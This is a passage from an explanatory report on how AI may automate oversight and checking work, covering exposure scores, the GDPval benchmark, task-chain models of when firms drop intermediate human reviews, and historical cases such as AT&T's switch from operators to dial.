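The weight matters just as much in real data. When Mouchel and colleagues used the standard weight of 0.5, the rank correlation between their adjusted index and the 2023 scores was 0.92. With a weight of 0, it fell to 0.54. The weight also determined which index gave the higher count of US workers in highly exposed occupations, those scoring above 0.5. With the standard weight, the count was 36.2 million under the 2023 scores and 30.1 million under the adjusted index. With a weight of 0, the counts were 5.5 million and 8.6 million.

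Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much weight a score should give to what AI could do with software that nobody has built yet. For a forecast, the right weight depends partly on the date. A weight near 0 describes what AI can do today with ordinary office tools, and a weight near 1 describes a time when employers have connected it to their records. A forecaster should therefore calculate the score with both weights and treat the difference as work that could become exposed to AI without any improvement in the models. This difference may be large for desk-based oversight because so many checks rely on confidential files.

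### Is judgement safe?

In Gan's data, white-collar occupations with more evaluation tend to have slightly higher scores for AI capability. The correlation between evaluation share and AI capability is 0.35, a moderate relationship that accounts for about 12 percent of the variation. Financial examiners, insurance underwriters and credit analysts are high on both measures. If AI were generally worse at judging work than producing it, occupations with more evaluation should have lower capability scores. The data therefore don't support the common assumption that AI will take over producing work while humans continue to judge it.

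One objection is that AI might be doing only the execution part of these jobs. This can explain less of the AI-capable share in jobs that contain more evaluation. Suppose a job has an execution share of 0.30 and an AI-capable share of 0.49, the white-collar average. Even if AI could do all of the execution, at least 0.19 of the job would have to be evaluation that AI can do, which is over a quarter of the job's evaluation.

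The positive correlation does not prove that judging is easier for AI than producing. White-collar occupations include healthcare practitioners, whose execution tasks are often physical, which alone could lower the capability scores of jobs with a lot of execution. Limiting the assumption to non-routine judgement does not help either, since Gan found almost no correlation (−0.07) between AI capability and how routine an occupation is. A forecaster therefore has to score each kind of judgement separately.

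AI may also become able to do an oversight task without replacing the people who do it. If Gan is right that there is an oversight residual, underwriters keep their role because of accountability, not because AI cannot assess a risk. A law or an insurer's policy would then keep the verdict with a human, and better AI would weaken the case for doing so.

### Testing AI on real work

All the scores so far come from reading task descriptions or counting uses. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how well AI does real work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. Each task took an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best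 model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. That model is now more than a year old, so the figure is a historical baseline.

Lund and colleagues report that on another test from 2025, the Remote Labor Index, AI agents completed only 2.5 percent of the remote-work tasks acceptably. Part of the gap between this result and GDPval's may come from how each test set up the work. GDPval's tasks came with full instructions and all the necessary files, and excluded work that required much tacit knowledge, personal data, the employer's own software or communication with other people. Compliance officers and financial examiners depend on most of these, so GDPval's results probably overstate how well the same models would have done in those jobs.

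Both benchmarks mostly measure how well AI produces work, but Patwardhan and colleagues also tested AI as a judge by training a model to compare pieces of work as the experts did. The model agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. Guessing between two options would give about 50 percent, so the AI judge did nearly as well as a second expert, though neither agreed with the experts very consistently. The researchers don't consider it a full substitute for experts, but it costs less than a human expert, who needed more than an hour for each comparison. On the much simpler job of scoring task statements, Gan's model came closer to the human consensus than individual coders did.

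GDPval also tested prompting GPT-5 to check its own work carefully, including how the finished pages looked. The share of agents that visually inspected their documents rose from 15 to 97 percent, and the model's success rate against human experts rose by 5 percentage points. But the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 percent, so many agents still missed errors or failed to fix them.

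These results do not measure whether an AI judge can decide if a single report is good enough, which is an essential part of oversight. Choosing the better of two reports does not establish this, because both could contain the same serious mistake. Agreement with experts also does not show which errors a judge misses, and overlooking a forged document could do far more harm than disagreeing with experts over style.

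An agency could run a more useful test on its own closed cases. It could take 200 licence applications whose correct outcomes it knows, add some with deliberate errors, and have an AI system and an experienced officer decide each one independently. It should record how many invalid applications the AI and the officer each approve, how many valid ones they each reject, and how long they each take. The first two figures would give the AI's error rates on that check, which a general exposure score cannot provide.

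## How the order of tasks decides which checks disappear first

A test on closed cases shows how well AI does one check, but whether an organisation will keep a person on that check also depends on the steps before and after it. In Demirer and colleagues' economic model of this effect, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps and chooses who does each one so as to use as little human time as possible.

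### Manual, augmented and automated steps

In the model, a step can be manual, augmented or automated. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the result. In an automated step, nobody checks the result, which passes straight to another AI step. Automated steps can therefore occur only in a chain, which is a run of consecutive AI steps where a person checks only the last output. A single augmented step counts as a chain of length one.

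Three numbers describe each step: the time a person needs to do it, the time a person needs to instruct AI and check one attempt (the verification cost), and the chance that an attempt is acceptable (the success probability, or q). If an attempt fails, AI tries again and the person checks again. This takes 1/q attempts on average (two if q is 0.5), so the expected human time for an augmented step is its verification cost divided by q.

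In a chain, every step has to succeed in the same attempt, so the probabilities multiply:

expected human time = verification cost of the last step ÷ (q of the first step × … × q of the last step)

Suppose two steps each have a q of 0.8 and take 5 minutes to check. Checking them separately takes an average of 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 minutes per step, or 12.5 minutes in total. Chaining them and checking once per attempt takes an average of 5 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 7.8 minutes. The chain takes less time, even though it fails more often than either step alone, because each attempt needs one check instead of two.

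The formula leaves out the cost of verifying the earlier steps. An expert might need an hour to check an intermediate result, but that hour adds nothing to the cost of a chain if nobody does the check. So if the final output is quick to check, a firm gains most by skipping the intermediate checks that take people longest.

### Why AI can get a step that people do better

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The last column shows the cheaper way to do each step on its own.

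| Step | Time for a person | Time to check AI once | q | Cheaper on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | Person: 25 (AI: 26.3) |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | Person: 6 (AI: 11.7) |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | AI: 4.4 (person: 8) |

Choosing the faster option for each step takes a total of 35.4 units of time. Chaining all three steps takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 units, less than half as long, although people are better at two of the steps. The chain succeeds only about once in four attempts, so the worker rejects about three outputs for every one they accept. The chain is still faster because each check takes 4 units, while the first step alone would take a person 25.

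AI fails at the second step 70 percent of the time. If that step could be chained only with the third, AI would not be assigned it, because chaining the two costs 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately. AI is assigned the second step because it does the steps on either side reliably, and giving the second to a person would split the chain. Demirer and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the person's advantage is, if the neighbouring steps are suitable. They also prove that, within such a group of three steps, making AI more reliable never returns a step to a person.

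### Drafting, reviewing and finalising a document

The same thing can happen to a human review. The next example is an illustration with made-up numbers, not one from Demirer and colleagues. An office drafts, reviews and finalises a document:

| Step | Minutes for a person | Minutes to check AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 20 | 4 |
| Reviewing | 3 | 5 |
| Finalising | 10 | 4 |

Checking an AI's review of a draft takes a person longer than reviewing the draft alone, because they have to read both the draft and the AI's comments. Even with a perfect AI, an AI-assisted review would take 5 minutes instead of 3. A forecaster who looked only at the review step would conclude that people will always do it.

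Suppose q is the same for all three steps. If AI drafts and finalises while a person reviews, the expected time is 4/q + 3 + 4/q, or 3 + 8/q. If AI does everything and a person checks the final document, the expected time is 4/q³.

| q | Human review kept | One full chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.64 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| 0.7 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 11.9 | 5.5 |

The full chain is cheaper once q exceeds about 0.64. The office then drops two intermediate checks at once, the human review and the check on the AI's draft, even though a person is still the cheaper reviewer. Intermediate checks can therefore disappear while people are still better at them, so a forecast based on when AI will review as well as a person may give a date that is too late.

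Total human time hardly changes at the switch. Just below the threshold, the person spends about 15.6 minutes per document checking the draft, reviewing it and checking the final version. Just above it, they spend about the same time reading final versions and rejecting most of them. Time sheets would not reveal the switch, so a forecaster who wants to detect it has to record which outputs people look at.

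The first step, drafting, also affects when the office hands the review to AI. If the office always checked the AI's draft separately, it would hand over the review only once q reached about 0.67. When q is between 0.64 and 0.67, the office hands over the review only because doing so joins drafting and finalising into one chain.

So far one person does all the human work, but many organisations want someone other than the author to review it. In a longer-run version of the model, Demirer and colleagues add the time it takes to pass work from one person to another. Suppose that sending the draft to a separate reviewer and getting it back takes 4 minutes in total, and that both people earn the same. Keeping the human review then costs 7 + 8/q, and the office drops it once q exceeds about 0.52. At first, AI takes over only the reviewing and finalising, and a person still checks the draft. That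 check is dropped at about 0.62. An independent reviewer is a better safeguard than an author reviewing their own work, but more expensive, so in this model independent review disappears sooner.

The longer-run version also ties wages to the skills a job requires. A chain requires only the skill to check its last output. A firm that can redesign its jobs therefore no longer has to pay for the expertise that the dropped checks needed, which could make those checks hard to bring back.

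### Finding the cheapest arrangement

Three steps allow 13 different arrangements, few enough to compare by hand. Twenty steps, about the average number of tasks in an O*NET occupation, allow about 166 million. Demirer and colleagues avoid comparing them all by working through the sequence from the start and keeping only the cheapest way to reach each point. If C[k] is the lowest cost of completing the first k steps, and C[0] is 0, then C[k] is the smallest of:

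- C[k − 1] + the time a person needs for step k
- C[j] + the cost of a chain from step j + 1 to step k, for every j smaller than k

In the first case a person does step k. In the second, step k is the end of a chain, which may have begun at any earlier point. With 20 steps this requires only 230 sums. For the document example with a q of 0.9, the calculation is:

| Steps completed | Options (minutes) | Cheapest |
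|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Person drafts: 20. AI drafts: 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Drafting and reviewing | Person reviews: 4.4 + 3 = 7.4. AI reviews separately: 4.4 + 5.6 = 10.0. AI drafts and reviews in a chain: 6.2 | 6.2 |
| All three | Person finalises: 6.2 + 10 = 16.2. AI finalises separately: 6.2 + 4.4 = 10.6. AI reviews and finalises in a chain: 4.4 + 4.9 = 9.4. Full chain: 5.5 | 5.5 |

The method can also be used to measure how much time a rule adds. If the law requires a human review, the forecaster deletes every option in which AI reviews, and the lowest total becomes 11.9 minutes, so the rule adds about 6.4 minutes per document. At a q of 0.7 it adds less than 3 minutes, so the incentive to drop the rule, or to comply with it only on paper, grows as AI improves.

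Repeating the calculation for rising values of q shows when the arrangement changes. Demirer and colleagues do something similar for two steps, writing q as αᵈ, where α is the general quality of AI and d is the difficulty of the step. One step is easy (d = 1) and the other is hard (d = 11). When α is below 0.5, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step. Above that, AI does both steps in a chain, although at an α of 0.92 it still fails at the hard step more than half the time. AI can therefore improve steadily for most of this range without taking over the hard step, and then take it over after one more small improvement. If the hard step is a check, a long period without change is weak evidence that the check is safe from automation.

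### What the model leaves out

Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check catches every error, so in their model a chain that often fails does little harm. That assumption is doubtful for real oversight. If q is 0.9 and the worker checking the finished document misses one flawed version in ten, about 3.6 percent of the documents they accept will be flawed. If the office instead kept the human review, and the checks on the draft and the final version each missed one flawed version in ten, at most about 2.2 percent would be flawed, and fewer if the review caught some of the bad drafts. An office that measured only time would see the missed errors as an improvement, because accepting a bad document lets the worker stop sooner, which cuts the chain's expected time from 5.5 to 5.3 minutes.

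Another simplification is that checking the last output takes the same time however many steps came before it. Someone checking a final document that nobody has reviewed will probably have to read it more carefully. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that chains are still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would take separately. In the document example, at a q of 0.9, the chain takes less time than keeping the human review until the final check more than doubles, from 4 minutes to about 8.7.

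The assumption that failures are independent could make chains look worse or better than they are. If AI fails at all three steps on the same difficult documents, a chain succeeds more often than q³, up to 90 percent of the time instead of 73 percent when q is 0.9. But the formula also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. If AI fails on a difficult document every time, retrying is useless and a person has to step in. An office would have to record the results of repeated attempts at the same cases to find out which effect is larger.

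The model also treats a review as one more step to complete, but a good review, by a person or an AI, can rescue a poor draft by catching its mistakes. A human review is therefore worth more than the 3 minutes in the example, and an AI review in the middle of a chain could raise the success rate above q³. However, an AI reviewer would add little if it shared the blind spots of the AI that wrote the draft.

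Because the model always has a person at the end of a chain, it can't predict whether the final check will disappear, which depends largely on law and liability.

### When the steps that suit AI are scattered

Chains form only where steps that AI does well are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with four steps. For each of the two steps that are easy for AI, a person needs 8 units of time, checking AI's work takes 6, and AI's chance of success (q) is 0.7. For each of the two hard steps, the figures are 6, 3.5 and 0.3. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two easy steps come first, AI does both in a chain, and the total falls to about 24.2. An average exposure score would be the same for both orders because the steps are the same.

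Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index to measure how scattered the suitable steps are. They imagine a planner who knows in advance which steps AI will get right at the first attempt. The planner uses one check for each unbroken run of successes (or has a person do the whole run, if that is cheaper) and handles every other step separately. The index is the expected cost of this plan, measured in checks. If every check takes the same time, the index lies between an eighth of the lowest possible cost and one and a quarter times that cost. It is therefore a rough guide, but it can be calculated with a single formula.

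Data on real workflows don't include times and success probabilities for every step, so the researchers use a simpler version:

index = (all steps − exposed steps + blocks of adjacent exposed steps) ÷ all steps

A documented process for product recalls in the aerospace and defence industry shows how one check can affect the index. Its six steps are initiating the recall, assessing the hazard, managing communications, submitting reports to regulators, auditing the recall's effectiveness and managing its termination. Suppose that AI can manage the communications, submit the reports and handle the termination, but cannot do the audit. The three exposed steps form two blocks, and the index is (6 − 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 0.83. If AI learns to do the audit, the four exposed steps form one block, and the index falls to (6 − 4 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5. This one new ability removes two human tasks: the audit and the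 check on the regulatory reports that came before it. Until then, the human audit interrupts the chain of AI steps, which is one of several ways that dependence between tasks can slow automation.

### Evidence from real sequences of tasks

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used the human ratings in the 2023 exposure scores to identify which steps AI could do. They used records of conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had matched to O*NET tasks, to identify which steps people already used AI for. They used two sources to determine the order of the steps.

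The first source was the Process Classification Framework, a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), a benchmarking organisation. The researchers took 525 groups of processes from it, including procurement and regulatory compliance, with 13,482 steps in total. These steps have no AI data, so the researchers gave each one the data of the most similar O*NET task if the match was close enough. Only 15 percent of the steps had such a match, and the researchers counted the rest as neither exposed to AI nor done with it. The second source was O*NET, with 872 occupations. The language model GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in the most plausible sequence.

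They tested three predictions:

| Prediction | Documented processes | O*NET occupations |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps occur in runs | Mean run of 1.16 steps, longer than in random orders | Mean run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders |
| AI use is more likely next to another AI step | Too little data | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely for each immediate neighbour, with controls |
| AI use is lower where exposed steps are scattered | Yes | No clear effect |

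The runs in the documented processes are short. Randomly reordering the steps already gives a mean run length of 1.09, so the actual order adds little to their length. Demirer and colleagues expect runs to lengthen as AI becomes more reliable, and their records date from an early stage of AI adoption.

The test of the second prediction compared similar tasks in different occupations. Without controls, a task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was. Part of this gap exists because some occupations use AI for everything. Controlling for the group of occupations or the type of work reduced the effect to between 4 and 6 points, which is still sizeable given that only 13 percent of all tasks had recorded AI use. Tasks two positions away had almost no effect, as expected if most chains are short.

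The fragmentation result is less certain. Among documented processes with equal exposure, a fragmentation index one standard deviation higher went with a share of steps done with AI that was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. The estimate was negative at every similarity threshold the researchers used to match steps with O*NET tasks, but it ranged from −0.11 to −0.63. In the O*NET data it was close to zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only where the order of steps is documented rather than generated by a model.

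This explanation assumes that APQC lists steps in the order people perform them. But APQC wrote in the framework's 2018 business rules that the order of elements "does not imply execution order". The recall process is an example, since a company would normally assess a hazard before it starts a recall. Demirer and colleagues concede that some steps could reasonably be listed in other orders, but they still treat the list as a record of how work proceeds. If neighbouring entries are mainly similar in subject, AI use could cluster because AI suits some subjects better than others, even if no firm is trying to reduce checking.

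There is better evidence that the language model can reconstruct a real order. The researchers tested it on computer logs of 215,715 cases, including traffic fines, hospital care for sepsis, loan applications and university travel claims. It put 79 percent of pairs of activities in the right order, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 96 percent for traffic fines to 49 percent for domestic travel claims, where the model mistook "Request Payment", one of the last steps, for the employee's first request. An organisation that has such logs would do better to use them than to ask a model.

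Demirer and colleagues stress that all of these results are associations and do not show that AI use at one step causes AI use at the next. The Claude records also don't show whether a person checked the work between two AI steps. If someone drafts with Claude, reads the draft carefully and then edits with Claude, those steps would count as a run of two. The data are consistent with firms dropping intermediate checks, but nobody has yet observed this directly on a large scale.

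### Applying the model to a compliance process

A forecaster can still use the model to find which checks in a particular process are most at risk. They need the steps in their real order, the time people spend on each, the time it takes to check AI's output, and AI's probability of success. APQC's *11.0 Manage Enterprise Risk, Compliance, Remediation, and Resiliency Definitions and Key Measures* (2026) is a possible source of steps, but the forecaster would have to confirm the order with people who do the work.

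Reporting suspicious transactions is a well-documented case. US banks and other financial firms must report possible money laundering to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) divides the work into six stages and estimates the time for three of them:

| Stage | Human time |
|---|---|
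| 1. Run a system that monitors transactions | No estimate |
| 2. Decide which alerts are false alarms | No estimate |
| 3. Gather information and build a case | No estimate |
| 4. Review the case and decide whether to report it | 20 minutes |
| 5. If not, record why | 25 minutes |
| 6. If so, write, file and store the report | 45 to 75 minutes for a standard report from a non-bank firm |

Each case leads to either stage 5 or stage 6, so the forecaster has to analyse the two branches separately. Cases can also go back a stage, for example when the reviewer asks for more information. The model has no such loops, so the simplest solution is to add the average time for repeated work to the stage concerned.

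Take a case that leads to a report, at a firm that files reports one at a time. Deciding takes a person 20 minutes, and writing and filing the report takes 60, leaving out storage. The other numbers are assumptions that the firm would have to replace with its own measurements. Checking a case that AI has built takes 10 minutes and checking a finished report takes 15. Checking AI's decision takes 20 minutes, as long as making it, because the person has to read the whole case either way. With the same q for every step, the cheapest arrangement changes twice:

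| q | What people do | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.57 | Check the case, decide, check the report | 20 + 25/q |
| About 0.57 to 0.69 | Check the case, check the report | 10/q + 15/q² |
| Above about 0.69 | Check the report | 15/q³ |

The decision whether to report is the first human task to be automated, followed by the check on the evidence. There is no estimate of how long a person takes to build a case, but the thresholds for these two tasks stay the same as long as building one takes more than about 18 minutes.

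Regulators may not accept this order. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, describes a "final decision maker", a person or committee authorized to decide whether to file a report. If a bank takes this to mean that a person must decide every case, the forecaster removes the options in which AI decides. At a q of 0.9, this raises the expected time per report from 20.6 to 47.8 minutes, so relaxing the expectation could save a firm about 27 minutes per report on average.

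The manual also calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment", which makes q hard to measure because two experienced reviewers may disagree about whether AI decided correctly. In a trial, several people should therefore judge each case independently, and the forecaster should run the calculation once with the strictest reviewer's results and once with the most lenient reviewer's.

The human times are also disputed. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* covers a survey done in response to FinCEN's figures, which average 1.98 hours per report. Longer human times would make the human decision disappear earlier. If deciding and checking the AI's decision each take an hour, the first threshold falls from 0.57 to about 0.39. The forecaster should therefore publish a range of thresholds rather than one.

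The other branch, where the firm decides not to report, has a more serious problem. A person who checks finished reports can notice one that the firm should not file, but not one that is missing because AI wrongly closed the case. FinCEN's fifth stage, a record of why the firm did not report, would give the person something to check. But FinCEN has since clarified that its rules don't require firms to document these decisions, according to JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*. Without a record, this branch has no final output for a person to check. FinCEN estimates that firms decided not to report about 3.2 million of the 5.6 million new cases they reviewed in 2019. A firm that hands these decisions to AI could keep a human check by having the AI write a short explanation for every closed case and having a person investigate a random sample from the original transactions.

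## When dependence between tasks delays automation

Dependence between tasks can delay automation when changing one task means changing many others. Office supervisors' judgements of their staff affect schedules, training, discipline and the handling of complaints, so an employer that gave those judgements to AI would have to change much of the office's other work too. When tasks form a chain, however, dependence leads firms to remove human checks early, because removing a check between two AI steps saves time.

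### How automating one task can raise the value of another

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the tasks, so one badly done task spoils the whole. The title refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker divides a fixed amount of time between the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

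Suppose a licensing officer has six hours a day to gather records, judge applications and write up decisions. Each hour spent on a task adds one point to its quality score, and output is the three scores multiplied together. AI can do any of the tasks with a score of 3.

| Tasks done by AI | Gathering | Judging | Writing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Gathering | 3 (AI) | 3 | 3 | 27 |
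| Gathering and writing | 3 (AI) | 6 | 3 (AI) | 54 |
| All three | 3 (AI) | 3 (AI) | 3 (AI) | 27 |

Without AI, one more point of judging quality adds 4 units of output (2 × 2). Once AI gathers the records, that extra point adds 9 (3 × 3), so the officer's judgement is worth more than twice as much. Output would rise slightly even if AI gathered records only half as well as the officer used to (1 × 3 × 3 = 9).

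The first AI tool adds 19 units of output and the second adds 27. If each tool costs the value of 20 units, buying one loses 1 unit, but buying both gains 6. At that price, neither tool is worth buying until AI's quality reaches about 2.8, and then both are. As in the chain model, a long period without change could therefore end suddenly, in this case with two tasks automated at once.

The third task is harder to automate because AI would be replacing an officer who now spends all six hours on judging and reaches a quality of 6. If the officer's pay is worth 6 units and a third tool also costs 20, the office would replace the officer only once AI's quality reached about 6.35. However, the three tasks are interchangeable in this example, so the officer could just as well be left gathering records while AI judges the applications. Judging stays human only if AI is worse at it than at the other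 tasks, or if a rule reserves it for people.

Employers also have a stronger incentive to automate the last task, because they save the whole salary only when no tasks remain for the worker. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* by aleximas gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. The investment is much more attractive if that is the only task a person still does than if 19 others remain. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk, including the job of someone who only reviews AI output.

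Some evidence supports the focus mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that higher average exposure reduces demand for an occupation, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their effort to the rest. In a field experiment reported in *Automation Enables Specialization*, supermarket cashiers who no longer had to collect payments scanned purchases over 10 percent faster. Scanning is very different from judging a licence application, though, and more time improves a judgement only if the reviewer was short of time before.

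The employer also has to let workers keep the time that automation frees. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers who no longer review routine documents might give clients better advice, or there might be less work and fewer lawyers. A licensing office receives a limited number of applications, so it could easily choose to employ fewer officers.

### Why AT&T took so long to replace its operators

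A task that many others depend on can take decades to automate, as the history of the telephone shows. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied AT&T, the dominant US telephone company for most of the twentieth century. Its operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and by the 1920s they made up over half its workforce. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T introduced its first dial telephones only in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978.

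The initial delay was partly technical, since machines didn't match operators' speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. But AT&T had also built its business around operators. Operators timed calls and wrote billing tickets, helped callers who didn't know a number, and handled emergencies. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial. It also had to supply new handsets and directories and teach the public to dial. Its costs shifted from wages to equipment, and it needed regulators' approval to change its prices accordingly.

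Feigenbaum and Gross call a task that interacts with all the others an "integral task". In their model, tasks that interact cost less when both are manual or both are automated. Suppose an activity such as billing costs 1 unit before any savings. Automating call switching saves 0.15, automating billing saves another 0.15, and using the same technology for both saves 0.2.

| What AT&T automates | Cost of the activity |
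|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Call switching only | 0.85 |
| Call switching and billing | 0.50 |

Automating only the switching makes the activity more expensive, so the firm automates nothing until the savings from automating everything justify the cost of the equipment.

AT&T's automation did not reduce the number of supervisors. In the smaller cities that Feigenbaum and Gross compared, the number of managers rose by about 9 percent after the switch to dial and the number of inspectors by about 5 percent, both from a low base, while total employment fell. The number of workers per manager fell by about 13, compared with an average of 22. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this to the loss of operators, because one supervisor had been able to watch a whole row of them. If AI replaces staff doing similar routine work, the number of supervisors may fall more slowly than the number of people they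 supervise.

### Market size and monopoly

Interdependence explains the late start better than it explains the 59 years from the first dial telephones to the last. Once AT&T had learned how to convert an exchange, the main factor was the size of the local market:

| City's rank by size in 1910 | Share at least partly mechanised by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
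| Below 500 | 7% |

The number of possible connections between telephone subscribers grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, while a city with 45,000 has over a billion. Manual switching therefore became far more complicated in big cities, where machines saved the most. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when AT&T converted it from manual switching.

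A licensing office has no close equivalent to the number of possible connections, but it does face a similar fixed cost of automation. An agency that handles 500 applications a year has to connect AI to its records and test it, just as one that handles 500,000 does. Large agencies will therefore probably automate their checks first, although small ones could catch up quickly by buying a system that others have already tested.

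AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so a lack of competition and limits on its return on capital could have slowed automation. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation instead encouraged investment, because AT&T could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. Other countries were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal organisations ran both networks, so the comparison doesn't show how fast competing firms would have moved. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed automation, because each firm would have had fewer customers to share the fixed cost, but they call the question difficult to resolve.

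AT&T is a better guide to the causes of delay than to its length, because it had to rewire exchanges and replace handsets, whereas an AI agent can often use an office's existing software and read documents written for people. The US Internal Revenue Service, which began using computers to process tax returns in the 1960s, is a closer parallel to oversight. Feigenbaum and Gross report that it needed a new system of taxpayer identification and had to move work from local branches to central offices. By contrast, they note that AI took over detecting financial fraud relatively quickly. Fraud detection is also a form of checking, but it fits into existing work with few other changes.

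### Tasks that make people better at other tasks

People may also keep doing a task that AI could do because doing it helps them with their other work. The economist Philip Trammell calls this a learning spillover. In an example quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. AI can write the code, but the programmer debugs unfamiliar code half as fast. Debugging then takes the whole day, and the AI saves no time.

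The same could happen to an auditor who spends 30 minutes gathering the evidence for a case and 30 minutes judging it. If AI gathers the evidence, but judging takes 50 minutes because the auditor doesn't know the file, the auditor saves 10 minutes instead of 30. If judging takes an hour or more, the auditor will keep gathering the evidence even though AI could do it. Once AI can also judge the case, automating both tasks saves the full hour. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell shows that automating the first few tasks in such a group has little or no effect on output, while automating the rest has a large effect.

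Low use of AI for a task is weak evidence that AI can't do it. If auditors still gather their own evidence, a forecaster should ask whether gathering it makes their judgements faster or more accurate. If it does, gathering and judging will probably be automated together, and the date depends on when AI can do the judging.

Spillovers can also build up over a career, as when someone learns to supervise a job by doing it. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers gain skill from the tasks they perform and some later become managers. Employers may automate junior work even if this leaves future overseers less skilled, because the employer who saves money now may not be the one who needs an experienced manager in ten years.

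### Which position in a team AI replaces

Some workers are hard to replace because they keep their colleagues working. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team of three who work in sequence. Each worker can see whether the previous one made an effort, but the manager sees only whether the project succeeds. If each worker shirks whenever the previous one does, shirking spreads and probably ruins the project, so everyone has a reason to work. AI always makes an effort, which stops shirking from spreading and so weakens that incentive.

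The manager can use AI for at most one position at a time, and does best by varying which one. The manager never replaces the middle worker, because that would cut the link between the other two. The last worker is the most likely to be replaced. Nobody comes after them to react if they slack off, so keeping them working takes higher pay, and replacing them saves the most money. If each person who slacks off halves the project's chance of success, the best plan is to use AI in the first position 45 percent of the time and in the last position 55 percent of the time.

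In another version of the model, every worker is connected to one central colleague, and AI never replaces that colleague. A supervisor who passes information between team members resembles this central worker, while a reviewer at the end of a process resembles the last worker. These comparisons are loose, because nobody in the model has authority over anyone else. The model also assumes that AI does every task as well as a person and at the same cost, so its results come entirely from how replacing a worker affects colleagues' motivation. Cheng and colleagues did not test the model on data from real teams.

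The chain model seems to imply the opposite, that the check in the middle is removed first. But a human reviewer can motivate only other people. If AI does the steps before and after the review, there is nobody to motivate, and the time saved by dropping the review matters more. A reviewer's job is therefore safest while people do those steps, and a forecaster should check whether they are about to be automated.

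### Testing how connected an oversight role is

To estimate whether dependence will delay the automation of an oversight role, a forecaster can ask three questions about it.

1. **How many other tasks use its output?** The forecaster should list everyone who acts on the verdict and what they do with it. The more of them there are, the more the employer has to change.

2. **Is the interface standard?** An interface is standard if the role receives and passes on information in a fixed form, such as a completed application and a pass or fail. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a machine with standard interfaces tends to split a job, because others can use its output without the worker's help. If running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context, the worker's job tends to become broader instead.

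3. **Can the employer change the role alone?** *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found that workers with access to Microsoft's Copilot spent less time on email, which they could change by themselves, but no less time in meetings, which they had to coordinate with colleagues. An oversight role is harder to change if other departments, outside firms or a regulator have to agree.

The table applies the questions to four roles. The answers are illustrative and will differ between employers.

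| Role | Tasks using its output | Standard interface? | Can change alone? | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening card payments for fraud | Few: release, block or investigate | Yes | Mostly | Short |
| Reviewing licence applications | Several: issuing, refusing, appeals | The verdict is, the reasons often aren't | Only if the law allows it | Moderate |
| Inspecting products on a production line | Several: shipping, repairs, machine settings | Yes, if there is a written specification | Only together with the line's equipment | Moderate |
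| Supervising an office team | Many: schedules, training, discipline, complaints | No | No | Long |

The way AI makes decisions can add to the delay. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change* that relying on AI makes decisions vary more, which causes problems when other decisions have to fit with them. If AI adjusts an office's schedule every morning, training and customer appointments have to move too. A fraud check can give a different answer for each payment without causing this problem, because the payments don't depend on one another.

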